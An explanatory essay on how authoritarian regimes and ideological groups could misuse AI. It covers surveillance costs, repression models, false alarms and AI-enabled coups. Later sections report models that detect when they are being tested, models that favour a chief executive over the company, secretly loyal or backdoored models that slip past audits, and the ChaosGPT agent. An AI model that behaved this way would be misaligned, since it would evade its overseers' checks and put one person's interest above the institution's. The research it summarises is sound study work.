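# AI in the hands of authoritarian governments and of ideological groups: the arguments and the evidence

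## What the two claims say, and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising a face or writing a letter. The first claim about its misuse is that authoritarian governments could use AI to watch, predict and control the people they rule. The second is that ideological groups could use it to build or release autonomous systems that do great damage. Ideological groups are non-state groups, or factions inside larger bodies, that act for a political, religious or philosophical cause.

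Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside made both claims early, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They call the danger from governments "top-down" misuse and the danger from individuals and groups "bottom-up" misuse. Their opening example of bottom-up misuse is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. Their top-down scenario is a small group that controls a whole population without enlisting millions of citizens as functionaries, because AI collects the information and acts on it. The extreme result is lock-in, where nobody can any longer remove or change a regime or a set of values. They add that a government that fears bottom-up attacks may respond with intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted few, which would bring on the top-down danger.

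The paper dates from the year GPT-4 came out, before AI agents were in wide use, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the AI of the time could not yet contribute to every risk they list. Each of the two claims also has a weaker form and a much stronger one, which are easy to confuse, and evidence for the weaker form may not support the stronger. AI could make repression cheaper without making a regime permanent, and it could help a violent group write propaganda without letting a dozen people do what once took an army.

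### Authoritarian governments and authoritarian practices

An authoritarian government is one with little political competition and few institutions able to hold its leaders to account. Political scientists treat this as a matter of degree. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores every country from 0 to 1, combining the quality of its elections and freedoms with the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive. On that basis, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. The autocracies include India and Indonesia as well as North Korea, and only 28% of the world's people live in "closed" autocracies, the most authoritarian kind, so a finding about surveillance in China may not apply in a country where opposition parties still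 compete for votes.

Labelling whole regimes as authoritarian also misses authoritarian practices in democracies. An authoritarian practice is an act of control or repression that escapes accountability, whoever commits it. The idea owes much to the political scientist Marlies Glasius, who sets a stricter test in *Taking off the blinkers* (2018). An organised set of people must engage in a pattern of actions that sabotages accountability by cutting off the public's access to information or disabling its voice. A single lie by a politician does not meet this test. In her view, repeated official allegations that millions of illegal migrants had voted in the US presidential election do, as does Hungary's 2010 media law, which let a party-controlled board impose ruinous fines on broadcasters.

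In a companion article, *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere* (2018), Glasius separates authoritarian practices from illiberal ones, which infringe a person's autonomy and dignity. Her example is the secret mass collection of data by the US National Security Agency. In her terms, the programme was illiberal because it intruded into private life, and authoritarian because its secrecy kept voters from judging it. The distinction matters for AI because a camera network can be intrusive even when its operators are accountable to a court.

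Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) apply the practice view to AI in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which compares six systems used in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They argue that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, lowers their cost and makes it harder to see who is responsible. They do not claim that AI creates these practices.

### The two problems of authoritarian rule

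Whether AI would strengthen an authoritarian ruler depends on what threatens the ruler. Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that every dictator faces two conflicts, one with the population shut out of power (the problem of control) and one with the allies the dictator needs in order to govern (the problem of power-sharing). Those allies include party figures and rich families, but the ones who matter most for AI belong to the coercive apparatus, which consists of the police, soldiers, security services and officials who carry out the ruler's orders and might someday refuse to.

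Svolik's figures show how dangerous a ruler's allies are. He counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by something other than natural death or a constitutional process, and the manner of the fall is clear for 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins and foreign interventions removed the other 36. Insiders include members of the inner circle and the government as well as the security forces, so the 205 removals can't all be counted as mutinies. The figures cover only leaders who fell, so they don't give the odds of a ruler falling.

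The two problems also overlap. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the protesters. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days soldiers had arrested him, and after a summary trial they executed him. Svolik uses the case to illustrate the problem of control, but Ceauşescu could no longer resist the protesters because the army refused to act against them.

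A ruler cannot solve this just by building a bigger army. As Svolik points out, the resources that let soldiers suppress the opposition also let them act against the regime or demand a lot in return for their loyalty. Tunisia's president Ben Ali kept his military small and poorly equipped for that reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, treats a ruler's dependence on security forces as a protection for everyone else, because the government has to avoid antagonising them too much, and individuals and whole units can refuse an order.

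AI could help a regime with each problem separately. Better identification and prediction would help it control the population. To depend less on people, it would also need machines that do the work of police and soldiers. A regime could have cameras that identify people and still need police to arrest them.

### Four things AI does

AI can identify people. A phone unlocks when its software matches the face in front of it to the owner's. The same kind of matching can identify people in a crowd by comparing faces on street cameras with those on a police list.

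It can also predict behaviour. For example, a bank's software blocks a card payment because the purchase does not resemble the customer's usual ones. Such predictions can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless person whom the system flags as a threat, and a false negative is a threat that the system misses. A false positive at a bank means that a customer has to make a phone call, but in a policing system it may mean that someone loses their freedom.

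Generative AI produces text and images, such as a tenant's letter to a landlord. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and these refusals matter to both claims. For example, a model might refuse to discuss a government's crimes or to explain how to make a nerve agent. What a model refuses depends on who trained it and under what laws.

Finally, AI can act as an agent, using tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. For example, an AI agent asked to arrange a weekend in Lisbon compares flights, fills in the forms and pays. An autonomous system is an AI agent or an AI-guided weapon that selects and carries out actions without a human approving each one, so an agent that asks for approval before every step is not an autonomous system.

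Sania and colleagues sort the authoritarian uses of AI into mass surveillance, predictive policing and control of information. These uses rely mostly on AI's ability to identify people, make predictions, and produce or filter text. The bottom-up claim also involves text generation, but its most alarming version depends on AI agents.

### Open-weight models and why nobody can recall them

Who can use these abilities depends heavily on how a developer releases its model. A model's weights, or trained parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its output. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private and users send in requests, so the developer can monitor for abuse, block accounts, and fix a fault for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. People often call these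 models "open source", which is usually wrong because the developer has kept the training data and training code private.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why a release of this kind is permanent. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but it cannot delete the copies that people have stored on their own machines or uploaded elsewhere. Anyone with a copy can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing, and share the altered version. If the developer later publishes a correction for a flaw, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. The report puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the permanence of a release matters more than it would if open-weight models were weak.

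Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. But they add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so at the frontier the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A small sect is not well resourced. They also see no substantial evidence that open release worsens loss of control, the situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back. The Chinese developer Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open models itself and so has a stake in the answer. This view on loss of control also doesn't settle the bottom-up claim, because a group that sets an agent loose on purpose is misusing a model, and Tse and colleagues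 do expect openness to raise the risk of misuse.

### Two readings of an "autonomous powerful entity"

To say that AI could turn an ideological group into an autonomous powerful entity is to say one of two quite different things.

On the group reading, the entity is the group itself, which gains power without needing many members, much money or a state sponsor. Armed groups have depended on all three, and this dependence limits them much as it limits a ruler. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), a note for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, gives examples. A shortage of translators has held back extremist propaganda, and language models remove that shortage. Iran supplied attack drones directly to three armed groups in Iraq in 2022, but a sponsor can stop supplying them. The note concludes that language models reduce the money and expertise needed to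 commit acts of terror. On this reading, the members still decide what to do, and the AI may be no more autonomous than a chatbot.

On the machine reading, the entity is an AI system that the group launches and that then acts on its own. The group may do nothing after the launch, and it could be a single person with no power. Hendrycks and colleagues point to ChaosGPT, a project that appeared a month after GPT-4 and turned that model into an agent instructed to destroy humanity. It gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it could not plan far ahead, break into computers, or survive and spread. People might launch a more capable agent out of malice, a belief that technology should advance faster, or a conviction that AIs deserve freedom. Those motives would belong to the people who launched it. Cook and colleagues, who discuss AI "as an independent entity" separately from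 AI as a tool, note that the system itself need not have an ideology.

The group reading should be judged by how much AI adds to what a group could already do, and the machine reading by whether a system keeps pursuing a harmful goal after its operators stop steering it and whether anyone can then shut it down. Weapons can fall under both readings, since a group might choose the battlefield while its drones select the targets. Cook and colleagues count at least 65 violent non-state actors able to deploy drones by 2023, but that figure is not evidence of autonomy if a person is flying each drone.

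### What each kind of evidence can show

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench the wrong remedy, while waiting for firm proof may leave people exposed to harm. So it helps to know how much each kind of evidence can establish.

Statistical studies compare places or periods with more and less AI surveillance and look for differences in outcomes such as protests. They can detect effects across a whole country, but a government expecting unrest may buy more cameras, so a correlation alone does not show which came first. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups of respondents different descriptions of a situation. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions caused the difference. But these experiments measure what people say they would do, which may not match what they actually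 do.

Case studies show how control works inside a particular system. Sania and colleagues trace six systems from first idea to current state, using procurement notices, audits and press investigations. They could choose only systems with enough public documentation in English, and they acknowledge gaps where the systems are covert, so their cases cannot show how common a problem is. Interviews with former fighters reveal habits and motives that no document records, but researchers can interview only those who survived, left and agreed to talk.

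In audits of AI models, researchers put the same questions to many models and record which ones refuse, leave out information or slant the answer. The results are direct evidence of what a model puts out, but not of what its readers come to believe. Similarly, experiments in which researchers coax a model into producing attack instructions show that a safeguard failed, but not whether the instructions would have helped anyone. That depends on uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from other available sources. To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group working without the model.

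*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer weakness in controlled tests of agents: some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found this so marked in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it declined to treat its own results as reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developers' intentions. Incidents outside the laboratory do not have this problem, and a single well-documented incident is enough to prove that something can happen. But a list of incidents cannot show how often it happens, because companies and governments choose what to disclose and a successful covert operation may never appear on the list.

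## The argument that AI surveillance secures a regime, and the problem of false alarms

The strongest top-down claim is that AI could make an authoritarian government almost impossible to remove. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as writing that governments might use powerful AI to repress their citizens in ways "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". Part of Amodei's reasoning is about machines replacing the people who carry out orders. The surveillance argument, which doesn't depend on that part, has four steps.

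The argument begins with cost: AI makes surveillance cheaper, so a government can watch everyone instead of only a list of suspects. The political scientist Feldstein lists savings over traditional surveillance among the main advantages AI offers an autocrat. Second, the government will find organisers sooner, because people planning a strike or a march have to contact each other and agree on a time and place, which leaves traces in their messages and movements. Third, the police can then arrest a few organisers at home instead of facing a crowd later. Finally, everyone else learns that organising is hopeless and doesn't try. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* compares this last effect to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's 18th-century design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether the guard in the central tower is watching them.

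The third step matters a great deal to a ruler because a government that arrests a dozen people before a crowd forms never has to give the kind of order that Ceauşescu's army refused.

### What it costs to watch a population

Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. By 1988 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers, according to the BStU, the agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, in a country of 16 million. That is one full-time employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85.

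Having a language model read the messages would cost far less. The following calculation uses assumed, round numbers. If a person writes 100 messages a day of 20 words each, that makes 730,000 words a year, or roughly a million tokens, the words and fragments of words by which developers charge for their models. The cheapest commercial models cost about 10 US cents per million tokens in 2025. At that price, reading everything this person writes in a year would cost 10 cents, and doing the same for 16 million people would cost $1.6 million. If each of the Stasi's full-time employees cost $20,000 a year today, the payroll alone would be $1.8 billion. Even a model ten times as expensive would cost less than 1% of that.

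The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because reading is only part of what a secret police does. Stasi officers also recruited informers, guarded buildings and interrogated people, and an informer could report what a friend had said over dinner. The government also needs access to the messages, which encryption may prevent. The Chinese government often has that access. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about immortality, after a live microphone had caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. The message appeared on the sender's computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

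Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, nevertheless doubts that AI has made control much cheaper overall. He cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" (its term for public security) in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. The estimate is too old to reflect any savings from today's language models, but it does show that reading messages could be a small part of the total. And if reading messages more cheaply produces many more suspects, the government will need people to deal with them.

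### A formal model of preventive repression

Technology makes surveillance easier, but phones and social media also make protests easier to organise. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) model both effects together using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose.

There are two players. The government chooses an amount of effort, r, to spend on preventive repression, which means identifying, tracking and disrupting opponents before they can mobilise. An opposition group chooses an amount of effort, p, to spend on organising. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The chance that the government stops the group in its infancy is S(r), which rises with r. If the government fails to stop it, the group brings the government down with probability G(p), which rises with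 p. The government therefore falls with probability:

(1 − S(r)) × G(p)

The government wants this number to be low, the opposition wants it to be high, and each wants to limit the burden of its own effort. Better technology makes additional effort easier for both.

A government that expects more organising represses more, because it has more to prevent, while an opposition that expects more repression organises less, because its effort is more likely to fail. Better technology therefore increases repression both by making it easier and by leading the government to prepare for opponents who can now organise more easily. Dragu and Lupu prove that in their model the amount of repression and the chance of stifling a group early on always rise as technology improves, even if the technology helps only the opposition. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, since organising becomes easier but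 also more likely to fail.

Dragu and Lupu say that the government's chance of falling may still go up or down. A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how. Let S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and let the costs of effort be r² for the government and p² for the opposition. The table gives the equilibrium (the pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone) before and after a new technology halves one or both costs.

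| Whose cost the technology halves | Repression (r) | Organising (p) | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Only the opposition's | 0.33 | 0.67 | 44% |
| Only the government's | 0.33 | 0.33 | 22% |

Repression rises in every case, but in one case the government ends up in more danger than before. AI surveillance is probably closer to the case in the last row. Dragu and Lupu cite facial recognition as a tool that helps governments monitor opponents but may be of little use to those opponents.

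The model also implies that human rights statistics can mislead. If prevention works, there will be fewer protests and so fewer shootings of protesters, and the country may appear to be growing less repressive. Dragu and Lupu expect fewer groups like Solidarity, the movement that challenged Poland's communist government, to emerge at all. Researchers who study only movements that have already formed will miss this effect and underestimate how much technology helps the government.

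The weak point here is the assumption behind S(r) that more repression always makes the government more likely to stop its opponents. In the model, the police never arrest the wrong people, and nobody joins the opposition because of how the police treated them.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) examine such mistakes in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A system that predicts who is dangerous estimates probabilities, so somebody has to decide how high a person's risk must be before the system flags them. With a lower threshold, the government catches more of its real opponents but also more harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that better engineering won't remove it, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt to surveillance, and officials have reasons to manipulate the measures.

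False alarms are a problem mostly because threats are rare. In a hypothetical city of 10 million people, 1,000 are organisers. On its loose setting, the surveillance system catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On its strict setting, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.01%.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 500 |
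| Harmless people flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Total flagged | about 100,900 | about 1,500 |
| Organisers as a share of those flagged | under 1% | about a third |

Almost 10 million people in the city are harmless, so even a 1% error rate produces about 100,000 false alarms. The strict setting gives the police a list they could work through in a few weeks, but the list leaves out half of the organisers.

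In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos uses similar proportions (100 real threats and 100,000 people wrongly flagged) and argues that false alarms create new opponents. People tolerate authoritarian rule partly because they expect the state to leave them alone if they comply, and a wrongful flag destroys that expectation. If even one in a hundred of those wrongly flagged became an organiser, the loose setting would create 1,000 organisers while catching 900.

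Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between flagging harmless people and missing real opponents, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten control around a sensitive moment, the public reacts, and the government suddenly loosens control and uses propaganda to repair the damage. Real opponents then have more room to act until the government tightens control again.

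The main example in this research is the end of China's zero-COVID policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, and in November 2022 protests broke out across the country. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On December 7 the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. According to *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a University of Georgia summary of the research, the policy's AI-enabled monitoring had flagged enormous portions of the population as potential risks.

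The example supports part of the theory, because it shows that restrictions on huge numbers of harmless people can cause unrest and that the government may then back down quickly. But it isn't a clear example of a government setting a threshold for dissent too low and then raising it. The monitoring was meant to find people who might carry a virus, and lockdowns confined people whether or not any system had flagged them individually. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention economic and administrative strain as a reason for the reversal.

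Anastasopoulos's other example, in the interview, fits the argument about false alarms even less well. During a banking scandal in Henan province, someone falsely labelled would-be protesters as COVID-positive to keep them from protesting. The public was outraged and the government had to back down. The labels were medically false, but they were applied to people who did plan to protest, so no system had wrongly predicted who would protest.

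There is better evidence that the Chinese state pays attention to the settings of AI systems. Since March 2022, its internet regulator has required major platforms to register recommendation systems that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and to update the filings when the systems change. Anastasopoulos and Lian interpret this as evidence of a continual struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate. But recommendation systems determine what users see, and the filings don't show how the police choose suspects.

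### What a second check would change

A government can recheck the people its system flags before it punishes anyone. Suppose that in the imaginary city a second system examines the 100,900 people on the first list, with the same error rates as the loose setting and errors independent of the first system's. It keeps 810 of the 900 organisers (90%) and 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless people (1%). The police now have about 1,810 names, nearly half of them organisers. The strict setting wrongly flagged just as many people but caught only 500 organisers. A third such check would leave 729 organisers among about 739 people, which would nearly remove the dilemma.

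This is a serious reply to the claim that no engineering can help, but its strength depends on the checks making unrelated mistakes. Two systems trained on the same police records will have learned the same prejudices. Some harmless people will also look suspicious to any system that uses phone records or location data, such as an organiser's cousin who calls him every day and lives in the same building. An organiser who leaves his phone at home may escape both checks. If the second system repeats the first one's mistake for 10% of the harmless people on the list, instead of 1%, the police are left with about 10,800 names, of which 810, or about one in thirteen, are organisers.

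Human reviewers might do better, because they can collect new evidence. Law cites leaked material, analysed by the research group InterSecLab, on the surveillance technology that China exports. In these systems, AI flags suspicious users, and human analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that inside China the party can also draw on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. A committee member who knows the cousin could quickly clear him. But a reviewer may simply agree with the computer's flag, particularly if letting a real organiser go would end the reviewer's career. One feature that Sania and colleagues found in the systems they studied was weak compliance by users, which nullified human oversight.

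Gathering new evidence also costs money. A secret police as large as the Stasi, relative to population, would have about 57,000 full-time employees in a city of 10 million. It could investigate all 100,900 people on the loose list with fewer than two cases per employee. A government with that many officers could tolerate many false alarms, but it wouldn't have saved much on officers.

### Deterrence by an inaccurate system

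False alarms weaken the fourth step of the argument, deterrence, less than they weaken the others. A resident deciding whether to organise a protest considers how much it would raise her chance of being flagged, whatever share of the people flagged are innocent. On the loose setting her chance rises from 1% to 90%, and on the strict setting from almost nothing to 50%. The loose setting therefore gives her the stronger reason to stay at home, even though more than 99% of the people it flags have done nothing. Deterrence would fail only if the system flagged harmless people nearly as often as organisers, because staying at home would then give her almost no protection.

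She also doesn't know the real numbers. Anastasopoulos accepts that much of AI's value to an authoritarian government comes from people's belief that the system sees everything. He and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", and think the fear will fade as people learn how to evade the system. That may be right for a population that can share what it learns, but the only way for one person to find out whether the government is bluffing is to risk arrest.

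*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a second formal model of deterrence, in which an authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how much of the population to observe and how severely to punish. Each person has a level of dissent they would like to express and a level of boldness. The authority wants to minimise both dissent and its spending on punishment. One of its best policies, which the paper calls draconian, is to tolerate no dissent, observe everyone and threaten a punishment severe enough to silence even the person who is hardest to deter. Everyone then censors themselves, so the authority never has to punish anyone.

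That result relies on strong assumptions. Under this policy the authority sees everything, so there are no false alarms. Everybody believes the threat completely, and people can't act together, which leaves out the organising that a ruler fears most. The model therefore doesn't resolve the calibration dilemma, but it does show that a country with few arrests might have surveillance so effective that there is nobody left to arrest.

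False alarms may also cause less anger than Anastasopoulos and Lian expect. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises work by the political scientist Zirui Yang on why citizens under authoritarian rule often show little opposition to censorship. Yang proposes that people come to see censorship as normal when censors also remove material that poses no clear political threat. This argument is strongest for mild penalties, because losing a harmless post does a person much less harm than a night in a cell. A government can also aim its harshest measures at a minority with little power to cause a backlash, as China did with the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

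Backlash therefore depends heavily on what happens to people after the system flags them. If the police only watch 100,000 people more closely, most of them will never find out, but if the police detain them, their families, neighbours and employers will know within a week.

### How surveillance can mislead the ruler

A ruler needs to know how angry the public is, as well as who the organisers are. If ordinary people are quietly furious about food prices or a lockdown, a small incident can set off an uprising that nobody organised. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, *Foreign Affairs*, 2022) argues that AI could leave authoritarian governments worse informed about this anger. Democratic leaders learn from elections, journalists and open complaints that a policy is failing. Authoritarian leaders suppress those sources and rely on officials whose careers depend on the figures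 they report. An AI system trained on those figures will tend to repeat the leader's own assumptions while appearing objective. If the police train it on arrest records, it will flag the groups they already distrust. They will then arrest more people from those groups, and the system will be trained on those arrests too.

China's response to the first COVID cases shows that technology matters little if officials don't want to use it. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities didn't use the system, and they punished the doctor who raised the alarm. Anastasopoulos expects a similar problem with AI surveillance. Regional officials want Beijing to think their regions are calm, so they play down signs of unrest, and systems trained on their reports get worse.

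Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, concedes that the *Foreign Affairs* article made claims about what was plausible but didn't test them. He points to a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang, described in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. He found that AI becomes less accurate at censorship as repression increases, especially during political crises. People who fear punishment keep quiet or write in code, so the system has few examples of real dissent to learn from. When a crisis comes, people start saying things that weren't in its training data. Training on more censored posts hardly helped.

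Training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped considerably. Yang and a co-author have since argued, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, that data from democracies is valuable for AI used in repression. Law is more doubtful, because people inside China use slang and wordplay that rarely appear on foreign platforms. He also cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias. Both views can be right, because foreign data can improve a censor's model without fully correcting its bias. Law even advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give censors new examples of coded language.

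Yang's result may also weaken as models change. He tested systems that learn what is sensitive from examples of Chinese posts. Large language models learn from text from around the world, including a lot of uncensored Chinese, so they already have much of the information those systems lacked. They might recognise a new pun from its context. They still can't detect an opinion that nobody has written down, and they can infer very little from a blank sheet of paper.

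Some data is harder to falsify than speech. PRIO notes that transport networks and payment systems also supply data to China's surveillance apparatus. Someone who never voices an opinion of the government still leaves a record at the ticket gate when he takes the metro to a meeting. Such records help governments find organisers but reveal little about why people are angry. Authoritarian governments have long learned that in other ways, such as through petitions and opinion polls that only officials may read, and they can continue to do so while using AI.

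The distortion argument therefore weakens the idea of an all-knowing ruler more than it weakens the four steps. Citizens who hide their views from the censor also hide them from each other, and people who don't know that their neighbours are angry are less likely to march. That silence protects the government in the short run but leads to bad policy later.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a formal model of dictatorship that doesn't involve AI, describes one way this could happen. Repression reduces the immediate threat to the dictator, but it also gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates for their loyalty more than their competence, and they are less able to stop him from making a disastrous decision.

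## The argument that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

A dictator who promotes loyal subordinates over able ones is safer but makes worse decisions. Capable machines that could not disobey could spare him that choice. The claim that AI will supply such machines goes further than the surveillance argument, because a regime that can identify every organiser still needs people to arrest them.

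### How refusal has ended regimes

On 11 March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, obeyed an order to fire on crowds protesting about bread and the war. The next morning, men of the Volynsky Regiment who had done some of the shooting killed their commander and refused to go out again. Most of the garrison joined the mutiny within two days, and on 15 March the tsar abdicated.

Officials and workers can refuse to cooperate too. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, as chancellor. The elected government fled, and millions of people joined a general strike. Senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days, though his troops still held the capital.

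Rulers know that the people they depend on may turn against them. The Forking Paths' *How Tyrants Fall* gives the example of Idi Amin, who murdered an estimated two-thirds of Uganda's army to rid it of potentially disloyal soldiers. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in his lectures that Stalin's Soviet Union and North Korea under the Kims have come close to rule by one person. Both regimes still employed huge numbers of guards and officials, so a ruler who needs many people can still be harsh. His dependence limits him only when enough of those people can refuse at the same time.

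### How AI could remove the check

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) gives the fullest account of how AI could end this dependence. It discusses AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The paper says that such AI is far beyond what existed when it was written.

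Their first concern is AI that is openly loyal to one person. A ruler has to earn a soldier's loyalty and keep it, but developers could train a machine to follow one person's orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so it sounds reasonable for him to ask that military robots obey him. If the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order in a constitutional crisis.

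Some of this loyalty may arise without anyone asking for it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models from different laboratories in the role of an employee with a human supervisor. The models took actions that served the chief executive's personal incentives at the company's expense. Comparison cases ruled out other explanations, such as the company being close to an earnings target. Helping a boss at the company's expense is very different from surrounding a parliament, but in both cases the system serves the person giving the orders when it should serve the institution.

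An AI system could also hide whom it serves. Davidson and colleagues imagine the head of an AI company ordering the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds later ones with the same loyalty, and some of these eventually control weapons. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish such a loyalty from a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Backdoors are already feasible. A system with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would look for ways to help its master in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own circumstances to do this, but may gain them in the near future. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small models a narrower hidden loyalty to one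 politician. Auditors mostly missed it when they could only question the models, but checks of the training data caught it.

An authoritarian ruler has as much reason to fear hidden loyalties in AI systems as to want them, because whoever trains his robots could take control of them. He may have no independent expert to check the robots for him.

The third concern is that a few people might have sole use of the most capable AI. Rising costs could leave only one or two organisations able to compete, or a government could merge the leading projects for security reasons. Within a project, researchers currently need access to the best models to do their jobs, but AI could take over their work. The project's leader would then have millions of expert AI advisers, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else could use, and no employees left to report wrongdoing.

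The small gap between open-weight and closed models counts against this argument. If anyone can download a model less than a year behind the best, a ruler's opponents will have capable AI advice too. Davidson and colleagues reply that once AI speeds up AI research, a model a few months behind could be enormously less capable. Downloading a model also doesn't give the opposition the computing power to run millions of copies of it.

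### A head of state's route

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger with short scenarios, several of them about a president. Put together, the scenarios give this route:

1. The president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put his directives first, with only minimal checks that they are legal. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts let him continue.
2. He now has the staff to use powers that previously existed mostly on paper. He can enforce minor laws selectively against his opponents and watch far more people. If AI replaces the officials of bodies meant to restrain him, such as the electoral commission, those bodies stop doing so.
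3. Citing national security, he brings the most advanced AI development under one agency and gains exclusive access to its best systems. They plan his campaigns and write his messages, and his party wins by landslides.
4. As tension with a foreign rival grows, the armed forces hurry to replace soldiers with robots. The robots obey him.
5. He has his AI systems stage a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power. He invokes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature. Robots don't refuse to clear the streets, and if workers go on strike, machines do their jobs. Later he can replace even the allies who helped him.

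A ruler who already controls the courts and elections can start at the fourth step. But the people he depends on have the most reason to stop him at that step, because his generals can see that the robots are meant to replace the army. The army could still remove him until the robots were able to defeat it.

Davidson and colleagues have a partial answer. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the other forces stayed out of the fight. A ruler might therefore need only a robotic personal guard, which he could buy by abusing the normal procurement process. If the rest of the army expected the guard to win, it might not intervene.

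Another objection is that armed forces adopt new technology cautiously. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, the military AI in use followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping its actions legal. Davidson and colleagues expect competition between countries to overcome this caution, particularly once AI researchers are producing new weapons quickly. Their argument is more convincing for weapons that win battles than for machines that control a city. A foreign war gives a government an urgent reason to buy drones that destroy tanks, but less reason to buy machines that search flats or guard prisoners.

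Whether a ruler could replace conscripts with robots also depends on cost. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A robot working around the clock would cost about $158,000 a year at the first price and less than $9,000 at the second. Most dictators would find it hard to afford to replace conscripts at the first price.

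*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes remedies meant for democracies, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. An authoritarian ruler won't impose these on himself, and limits that AI companies set on military use will bind him only if he needs those companies' products.

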